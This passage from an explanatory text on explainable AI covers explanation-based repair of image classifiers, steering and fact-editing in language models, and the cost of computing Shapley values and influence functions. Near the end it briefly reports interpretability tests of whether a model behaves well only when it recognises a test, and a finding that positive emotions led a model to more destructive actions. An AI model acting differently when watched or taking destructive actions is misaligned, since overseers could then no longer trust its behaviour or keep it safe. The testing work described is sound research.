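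Schramowski and colleagues first tested both versions on small pictures of clothing with decoy pixels that revealed the right answer during training. On test images where the decoys no longer helped, the uncorrected network scored 48%. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same score as the penalty. A program played the part of the person and marked every irrelevant pixel correctly, which real people will not do. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, found that crowd workers gave richer feedback when they saw explanations, which is some evidence that people can give useful corrections.

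The team then returned to the horse example and trained a network on five classes from the same collection of photographs. Its explanations again highlighted the source tag. After the team marked the tag's location and retrained the network with the penalty, the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy probably fell because the tags also appear in the test photographs, which gives an advantage to a model that uses them, but retraining could also have made the network worse at recognising animals.

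Their experiment with sugar-beet leaves separates these possibilities better. A network classified leaf samples as healthy or infected with 99% accuracy, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Plant specialists found this suspiciously good. The explanations showed that the network was relying on the agar, the gel on which the samples lay. Retraining it with a penalty for using the background lowered accuracy to 95%. Schramowski and colleagues then removed the background cue by replacing the background with a uniform average colour. When they took the average from the whole image, the original network's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level, while the corrected network scored 82%. When they took it from the background alone, the original scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. The correction therefore helped in both tests, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on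 how they removed the cue.

### Repairs that need no explanation

Once a developer knows about the source tag, she needs no explanation to crop it out, paste it onto pictures of other animals, or collect horse photographs without it. In 2023, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, a repair that takes even less work. The last layer of an image classifier reaches an answer by weighting the features that the earlier layers have computed, such as shapes and textures. Kirichenko and colleagues assume that a network which relies on the tag has also learned what a horse looks like, but gives the tag too much weight. They therefore leave the earlier layers unchanged and refit the last one on a small balanced set, with equal numbers of horses and other animals, with and without tags.

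Delzer and Bender report that in their experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to the leading alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to whichever group of images the network currently handles worst.

If refitting a single layer is enough to correct the model, penalizing its explanations seems needlessly complicated. The usual reply is that developers can't balance the data until they know about the tag and which images contain it. An explanation is one way to find out, though a doctor's suspicion or repeated failures in use might also reveal the tag. This reply supports using explanations for diagnosis, though whether developers discover unknown cues with them is a separate question. It does not show that explanations help with the repair itself. Two studies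 from 2026 tested whether they do.

### Explanation-based repairs against the alternatives

Delzer and Bender compared five methods on image classifiers with a known false cue. The cues included a watermark on photographs of smiling people, the hospital's characteristic colouring on slides of tumour tissue, and the size of ovarian follicles, which is not a valid sign of their maturity. Every training set except the follicle one had only 800 images, and as few as eight images in a class broke the pattern.

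Three of the methods come from research on explanations. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes the activity along that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it, much as Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to a pixel. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the object has changed. If only the watermark is different, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, as a counterexample.

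The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups of images (each class, with and without the cue), so a model cannot score well by relying on the cue.

| Method | Needs labels for the cue | Mean over nine training sets | Follicles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| Refitting the last layer | Yes | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | 76.6% |
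| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | No | 84.1% | 83.9% |

The explanation-based methods did better on average, but the comparison put last-layer refitting at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the layer on images that the network had already seen in training. Most datasets had eight of these images per group, and the network usually classified them all correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicle dataset, which had 93 per group, refitting gained ten points and came within about one point of CFKD.

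CFKD also had an advantage because its teacher was a second network, trained on balanced data that the other methods never received. Delzer and Bender use this network as a stand-in for a human expert, which is reasonable if an expert would be equally reliable and willing to check thousands of altered images. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. Despite its advantage, CFKD made no difference on one of the two tumour sets, where refitting did best.

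Most of these methods require reliable labels showing which images contain the cue, so knowing that the cue exists is not enough. Delzer and Bender also tried to get these labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine training sets, even though they knew which cue to look for. On the portraits where gender was the false cue for blond hair, SpRAy often grouped the images by background colour instead of gender. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, refitting reached 76.1% instead of 82.7%, and RR-ClArC fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model.

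In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) gave the training algorithm the same human knowledge in different forms and compared the results. Their images showed clothing against photographic backgrounds, with one of three false cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with the item, or a colour cast over the whole picture. Each image had a mask marking the clothing. One method used the mask to penalise attributions outside the clothing, and another rewarded attributions that matched the mask. A third did not use explanations and instead trained the network on additional copies of the images with everything but the clothing blanked out.

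On test images where the cue was random, the blanked-out copies raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. The methods that acted on explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points, but they increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points. These figures are favourable to every method, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the same test images.

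Blanking out the background worked best where the cue lay outside the clothing. It helped less against the colour cast, which also tints the clothing. The penalties were more competitive there, but their gains were still small. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training data contained no false cue. Dembinsky and colleagues used artificial images and did not test last-layer refitting, so their results don't show how it compares with the penalty. But the results suggest that a developer who knows which part of an image matters should first use that knowledge to change the training data. The earlier clothing experiment by Schramowski and colleagues also supports this, since three counterexamples per image did as well as the penalty.

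The penalty may be a poor way to use what people know. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that its method of training on human reasons beat a gradient penalty on three datasets with false cues, but the method's developers ran the comparison themselves.

Dembinsky and colleagues also found that a repaired model's explanations can make the repair look better than it is. They combined several of the methods to train one network on images where the corner square matched the item 95% of the time. The network became more accurate without the cue, and its heat maps moved from the square to the clothing. But the heat maps also became less faithful, because the pixels they ranked highest were a worse guide to which pixels changed the output when altered. The explanations had apparently moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had. A developer who checked only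 the new heat maps would therefore overestimate how well the repair had worked. To measure that, she needs test images in which the square doesn't match the item, and she can make those only if she knows about the square.

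## Can knowledge of a language model's internals be used to change its behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Suppose the lender follows Górski's suggestion and uses one to write its refusal letters. The facts in the letters are right, but the tone is too reassuring, with repeated promises that the applicant's next application will succeed. The developer can't fix this by marking an irrelevant input, as Ross and colleagues did with images, because the fault is in how the model writes.

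She has three options, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026) distinguishes by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples. Prompting changes the input, for instance by adding an instruction not to predict future decisions. Steering changes the numbers that the network computes as it generates text, without changing the weights or the prompt.

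### How a direction can stand for a trait

The network represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, so information accumulates. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects.

Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of the numbers. Later layers process an activation largely through weighted sums, each of which measures how far the activation extends in one direction. If training has made a certain combination large whenever a text is reassuring, later layers can respond to it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combines it with a second hypothesis, superposition, to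 explain how a network could hold more concepts than an activation has numbers. A space with thousands of dimensions can contain far more than thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles, and such directions interfere with each other only a little. Both hypotheses are working assumptions, and some researchers contest the first.

### Steering with a difference of means

The simplest way to find a direction uses labelled examples:

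1. The developer collects texts that show the trait and texts that do not.
2. She runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer.
3. She averages each set and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the vector v.
4. While the model writes, software replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.

If a model's activations had only two numbers, two reassuring letters might give (5, 2) and (7, 4), with a mean of (6, 3). Two plain letters might give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the plain mean from the reassuring mean gives v = (4, 1). If the activation is (5, 3) while the model drafts a letter, adding αv with α = −0.5 moves it to (3, 2.5), closer to the plain letters.

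The same vector can also detect the trait. Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in v and adding the products gives 27 for the average reassuring letter and 10 for the average plain one. The draft at (5, 3) scores 23, so the developer could flag it without changing anything.

If α is close to zero, the letters hardly change. If it is −5, the activation moves to (−15, −2), far from anything the model produced in the examples, and the later layers may turn it into nonsense. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off by pushing a model to mention chosen topics. With every method, a stronger push made the model follow the user's instruction less well. When the push was applied at earlier layers, strengthening it made the topic more prominent and then less so, while at later layers the topic mostly kept becoming more prominent.

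### Finding directions without labelled examples

A difference of means can only find a trait that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what they should represent. It is a second, smaller network that takes in the model's activations and learns to reproduce them from a few active parts, called features. Templeton and colleagues write the reconstruction of an activation x as

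x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. A feature's activity is zero or positive. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature, so the network learns to use few of them at a time. After training, a person or another language model names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

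Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on a given token on average. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

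One of the features responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog. To steer with a feature, software fixes the feature's activity at a chosen value, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

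Five months after Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change", the company's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported that strong steering made the same model less capable. Researchers steered it with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's score on a general knowledge exam stayed roughly stable. Outside that range the score fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable.

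Even within the safe range, changing one feature also affected other behaviours. When researchers turned a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias up from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that a feature's name, which describes the texts that activate it, does not reliably predict how the feature affects the output. More encouragingly, a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories of one test without reducing accuracy. But the researchers tested only 29 features out of millions and estimated each answer from only ten attempts.

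O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a safety application (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*). Turning up features linked to refusal made a model refuse more unsafe requests, but its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell as the strength increased. None of its benchmark answers was a refusal, so the drop did not come from the model declining harmless questions.

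### Editing a stored fact

Steering acts only while the model runs, so a developer who wants a lasting change can edit the weights instead. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to do this by first understanding the model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They tried to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle and the software saves every activation. In the second, random noise added to the name "Space Needle" makes the right answer, "Seattle", unlikely. The third run repeats the second but restores one saved activation, or a few neighbouring ones. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activations carried the information needed for the answer.

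Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came from the feedforward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that this part works like a lookup table, in which the subject's name produces a key k and a weight matrix W turns the key into a value that holds facts about the subject.

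Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one entry in the table. It first searches for a value u that would make the model give the new answer, and then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (u − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying Ŵ by the key k gives exactly u, because the added term supplies the difference between the old value and the new one. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it keeps changes to other entries small.

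The hard part of editing a model is changing one fact wherever it is relevant without changing other facts. Meng and colleagues inserted false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They checked how often the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the original, whether it still did when they reworded the question, and whether its answers about similar subjects stayed correct.

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
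|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan the same field as before. But ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a model that has learned a new location for the Space Needle may still name it as Seattle's landmark. Human readers also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from a model trained with the more cautious kind of fine-tuning.

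### Does it help to know where the fact is?

ROME seemed to show that understanding a model helps people control it, because tracing pointed to the middle layers and editing a middle layer worked. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and found many of them outside the layers that researchers usually edit. If location matters, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing finds the fact than elsewhere.

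A stronger trace did not make a fact easier to edit. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. A developer would do best to edit the same early-to-middle layer every time, regardless of the tracing results.

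Hase and colleagues then looked for a link between tracing results and editing success in other tasks. They erased facts, strengthened them, and forced the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Only the last task showed a clear link, and even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success. That task closely imitates the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

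They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing therefore finds where the information is, not necessarily where a change would be most effective. A successful edit is also weak evidence about where a fact is stored, because an edit elsewhere might have worked equally well. ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last.

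This weakens the claim that understanding brings control, but does not refute it. ROME also relies on other knowledge about the model, including the idea of a lookup table and the importance of the last token in the subject's name. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to establish that token's role. They studied short English statements in two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Their results contradict the seemingly obvious assumption that the best place to intervene is where the information is located.

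### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods on a larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoders and tried to make two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each concept into replies to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A separate test measured how well each method distinguished texts containing the concept from texts without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

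| Method | Detecting the concept (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that acts on activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
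| Linear probe (a direction trained only to detect) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly did best, and its lead over steering was greater on the larger model. On the smaller Gemma model, prompting scored about 0.7, not far above ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method. On the larger one, prompting scored nearly 1.1, while ReFT-r1 did no better than before. The best methods that act on activations, LoReFT and ReFT-r1, learn their changes from examples by ordinary training, so nobody has to understand the model's internals first.

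The two columns show the same pattern that Hase and colleagues found, in another setting. A linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model produce it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to pick a better feature from the sparse autoencoder, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

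The autoencoders may have done badly because their features had poor labels, which Wu and colleagues considered part of the reason. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, the autoencoder's steering score came close to LoRA's in AxBench. Most of the improvement remained when they stopped screening features for their effect on the output, so these features tended both to detect a topic and to make the model produce it.

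Their result is narrower than it sounds. LoRA's score came from the original 500 concepts, not the forum tags, and the tags seem to be easier, since prompting also did better on them. Prompting still stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature, whereas the lender's developer needs a feature for false reassurance, and there may not be one. The researchers describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

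Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others, whereas the usual steering methods intervene at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern by varying its strength from token to token. It outperformed earlier steering methods, and they report that it compares favourably with prompting on two of their three benchmarks, one of them AxBench. This is the best evidence so far that steering can match prompting, and here studying the internals led to a better way of changing behaviour. However, the method needs a successful prompt to learn from, and its inventors ran the comparison.

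How well steering works also depends on how specific the goal is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared steering with prompting on personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. Steering matched or beat prompting for the broadest traits but fell well behind for more specific ones, while prompting worked about equally well at all three levels. A developer might therefore do well with steering to make letters sound generally less cheerful, but should probably write an instruction if the letters must stay friendly and never predict a future decision.

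For most purposes, then, prompting has worked best so far. Steering has done better than prompting for broad traits and in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, and editing has done better than simple fine-tuning at changing single facts in older models. There is less evidence on how fine-tuning compares in general, because most studies compare steering methods only with each other or with prompts, as *From Weights to Activations* points out. AxBench also measures how well a method can add a topic to a cooperative conversation. This suits prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions, and it doesn't cover cases where a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions.

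### Traits that appear during training

Prompting helps less when fine-tuning changes a model's character. If the lender fine-tunes its model on letters that customers rated highly, the model may learn to flatter. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed persona vectors for this problem. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer supplies only a description of the trait in plain language. Software then produces the contrasting examples and computes the difference of means, as in the steps above.

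A developer can use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present, or subtract it after training to suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. If the added vector already supplies the flattery found in the training examples, training changes the weights less to produce it. Subtracting the vector after training tended to lower the model's general abilities, while adding it during training did less harm. They tested this on two small open models and a few traits, including flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook, other researchers have since built vectors for both ends of the five standard personality dimensions and combined them.

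Developers also intervene on the internals of their largest models, mainly to test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which the company then considered its most capable model. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic looked for activations indicating that the model was treating a situation as a test, even when its text did not mention this, and then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. Such experiments help developers find out whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test.

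In another experiment from the same system card, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card. If that is right, a developer who steered a model towards a cheerful tone could make it more dangerous, and she would not find this out by reading the letters it writes.

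## What does it cost to compute an explanation?

A person can divide the refused applicant's 50 lost points by hand in a few minutes, but the same calculation for a model with 30 inputs would take a computer days. Explanations require computing that recurs with every explanation, computing that developers do once for each model, and people's time. Many of the faster methods replace one of these requirements with another.

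### Counting the evaluations

The Shapley formula uses the value v(S) for every subset S of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Each additional input doubles the number of subsets, so the applicant's three facts have 8 and a model with 30 inputs has 1,073,741,824.

SHAP also averages each v(S) over the reference cases that fill in for missing inputs. With 100 reference cases, exact values for a 30-input model take about 107 billion model evaluations. A computer that evaluates the model 100,000 times a second would need more than 12 days for one applicant.

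Software therefore estimates the values from a sample. The simplest method is to draw some orders of the inputs at random and average each input's contribution. In the woman's case, low income subtracts 10 points in half of the orders and 30 in the other half, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 10. With m random orders, the estimate typically misses the true value of 20 by about 10/√m points, which is 2 points for 25 orders and 1 point for 100. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much computation.

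The missed payment lowers her score by 20 points in every order, so its estimate is exact from the first order sampled. Only inputs whose effects depend on other inputs have a sampling error. That error can still affect her letter, because her income and her missed payment tie at 20 points each. With 25 random orders, the estimate for income could easily come out at 18 or 22, and chance would decide which reason the lender listed first.

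Sampling orders in pairs reduces this error. If the software follows each order with its reverse, income comes before the short stay in one and after it in the other, and the two contributions average exactly 20. This gives exact results only if inputs interact two at a time, but it often helps in other cases. *kernelshap*, a package for the statistical language R, uses paired sampling for larger models and calculates exact values by default for up to eight inputs.

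The main SHAP package has a similar tool, Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The documentation of SHAP gives the default sample size as 2n + 2,048. It calls this the number of times the tool re-evaluates the model, but Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the manual for another version, explains that the number counts subsets. The software has to evaluate each subset with every reference case, so the total is much larger:

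| Inputs | Possible subsets | Subsets used by default | Evaluations with 100 reference cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | all 8 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | all 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 2,108 | 210,800 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2,248 | 224,800 |

For 30 inputs, the computer in the earlier example would finish in about two seconds. But the default barely grows with the number of inputs, so it limits the work without guaranteeing any particular accuracy.

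For larger problems, the documentation suggests using a single reference case or a small summary of the data. Using one reference case would reduce 210,800 evaluations to 2,108, but changing the reference cases can change the result. Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP has kept only the ten most important inputs by default, so a lender whose model has 30 inputs would get no share for the other twenty unless it changed the setting.

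### Which models allow an exact answer

Some models are structured so that an algorithm can find exact Shapley values without going through every subset of inputs. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is possible. It uses the original definition of SHAP, in which v(S) is the average output among cases that share the applicant's values for the inputs in S.

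A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. The hard problems are either NP-hard or #P-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a solution to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for either, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

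| Assumption about the inputs | Exact values are tractable for | Exact values are intractable for |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent of each other | Linear regression, decision trees, random forests and other sums of trees, factorization machines, certain logical circuits | Logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid units, naive Bayes classifiers, logical formulas in general (all #P-hard) |
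| They depend on one shared variable (a naive Bayes distribution) | None of these models | All of these models (NP-hard) |
| They occur exactly as in a given dataset | None of these models | All of these models (#P-hard) |

The first row follows from a theorem that, for independent inputs, Shapley values are about as hard to compute as the model's average output. The formula gives every subset of the same size the same weight, so it needs only the total for each size. Let Vₖ be the sum of v(S) over all subsets of size k. For yes-or-no inputs,

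V₀ + zV₁ + z²V₂ + … + zⁿVₙ = (1 + z)ⁿ E_z,

where E_z is the model's average output after raising each input's probability p of matching the applicant's value to (p + z)/(1 + z). Computing this average for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 equations, which is enough to find all the totals. Doing this with one input present and then absent gives that input's Shapley value.

The lender's rule is tractable to explain because it is a factorization machine, a linear model with extra terms for combinations of inputs. Logistic regression, the method FICO uses, is intractable. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that even its average output is #P-hard to compute, because the model uses a curve to convert its weighted sum into a probability.

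A lender can avoid this problem by explaining the weighted sum before the conversion. The sum is a linear model, so if a missing input counts as zero, each input's exact Shapley value is the weight times the input, φᵢ = wᵢxᵢ (*Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, 2023), which takes one multiplication to compute.

The results for related inputs are more discouraging, because they hold even for a model that just repeats one of its inputs. Averaging over a whole dataset is quick, but each subset of the applicant's facts matches a different group of people in it, and averaging over all these groups is slow.

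All these results concern exact values and the hardest cases in each class. They don't rule out a good estimate, or an exact answer for a particular small model. Kernel SHAP, as documented, avoids part of the difficulty by filling gaps with reference values, whether or not they fit the applicant's other facts. This can create files that no real person would have, such as one with a large mortgage payment but no mortgage.

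### Why tree models are fast to explain

TreeSHAP calculates attributions for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, such as random forests. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP and reports that its running time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. This quantity does not depend on the number of possible subsets of the inputs. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, it is about 1.2 million.

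The algorithm sends all the subsets down a tree together. Where the tree branches on income, the subsets that include income follow the applicant's branch. The algorithm splits the weight of the others between both branches, in proportion to the training cases that went each way. It records only the proportion of subsets of each size that reaches each leaf, so it never lists the subsets individually. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the D² in the running time to D, which would make the computation up to six times faster in this example, ignoring fixed overhead.

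TreeSHAP's speed depends on that rule for missing inputs. Suppose 10% of all applicants have missed a payment, but 20% of low-income applicants have. If a tree splits on missed payments first and the subset includes only a applicant's low income, TreeSHAP weights the two branches 90 to 10. The original definition of SHAP requires 80 to 20, because the applicant's income is already known.

TreeSHAP is therefore exact under its own rule but not, in general, under the original definition. Van den Broeck and colleagues gave an example in which the two differ and proved that the problem TreeSHAP was meant to solve is #P-hard. Exact values for trees are tractable if the inputs are independent, but facts about borrowers are rarely independent.

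### Training a second model to explain the first

A lender that needs many explanations can pay most of the cost in advance. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a second network that takes in an applicant's file and produces estimates of all her Shapley values in one step. They don't need the correct values as training examples. Instead, training minimises the average of

[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ gᵢ(x)]²

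over many applicants x and random subsets S, where ∅ is the empty subset, gᵢ(x) is the network's estimate for input i, and the sum covers the inputs in S. If the subsets are drawn with the right probabilities and the estimates have to add up to the total, the best possible solution is the set of Shapley values.

In Jethani and colleagues' experiments with tabular and image data, the trained network was orders of magnitude faster than methods that compute each explanation from scratch. Because the network must first be trained, whether it saves computation overall depends on how many explanations are needed. If training took 100 million model evaluations and the other methods used 210,800 per explanation, the network would need fewer evaluations overall after about 475 explanations.

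The lender has to retrain the explainer whenever it refits the credit model, and has to validate the explainer too. A developer who doubts a sampled estimate can draw more samples, but running the explainer again gives the same answer, including any error it makes about unusual applicants.

### Long inputs to language models

In a language model, every token is an input. If the lender used one to assess a 1,000-token statement from an applicant, Kernel SHAP would by default sample 4,048 subsets of the tokens and run the model at least once for each. The regression would then estimate 1,000 values from those runs.

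Treating each sentence as one input makes the estimates more stable. Forty sentences would still need 2,128 subsets, about half as many, but the regression would have only 40 values to estimate. The explanation would identify a sentence but not which word in it mattered. SHAP can also arrange inputs in a hierarchy of groups and calculate Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that accounts for the grouping.

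Derivatives take much less computation. After one run of the model, a backward pass calculates how a small change in each token's representation would affect the output, for all tokens at once. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each derivative by the input to estimate how much each token contributed to a neuron's activity. The calculation treats the network as linear around the given text, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing a word altogether.

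Looking only at the last few words could reduce the computation further, but Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their test texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the test is weak evidence about how well the method works on long documents.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

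Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example, but doing this for every example would be far too expensive for a language model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar. The standard approximation is

f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

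Here θ is the trained weights, θ₋ᵢ is the weights after training without example i, N is the number of examples and f is the output of interest. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ describes how example i pulls on the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training error curves. Its inverse converts the pull into a change in the weights, and ∇f describes how the output responds to that change.

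The formula is easy to check in a model with a single weight. Suppose a lender predicts a 10% default rate for everyone because 10 of its 100 past borrowers defaulted. If it measures error as half the squared difference, H is 1, and the formula predicts that removing one defaulter would lower the rate by 0.9/100, or 0.90 percentage points. Recomputing the rate without that borrower gives 9/99, which is 0.91 points lower.

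The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries, or about four million terabytes at four bytes each, so researchers approximate it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the standard approximation, EK-FAC, as taking so much time and storage to set up that it is worthwhile only for someone who needs many influence scores.

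The paper's alternative avoids the Hessian by sampling weights near the trained ones and observing which training examples' errors vary together with the output. On the largest models tested from Pythia, a family of open language models, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of graphics memory. The test used 400 training sequences and 18 queries. At this scale, it compared only speed and memory use, because retraining the models to check the scores would have taken too much computation.

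Limited computing power still restricts what researchers can check. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation from November, used small models with the GPT-2 architecture, searched only a sample of the main training data, and trained with a single random seed. Influence scores vary with the seed, so repeated training runs would have been useful, but the researchers lacked the computing power. Even with more computing power, the influence formula would approximate something other than the result of retraining from scratch, because a neural network's training error has no single lowest point.

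A lender with a small credit model can find out whether the factory town's records caused the combined penalty by removing those records and retraining the model.

### Sparse autoencoders for a whole network

Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into readable features, take a lot of computing to train, but only once for each model. The best-documented early figures come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. It has more than 400 autoencoders, not counting versions with different settings, with over 30 million features in total. The work used more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. This was also about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models studied (Google DeepMind, 2024).

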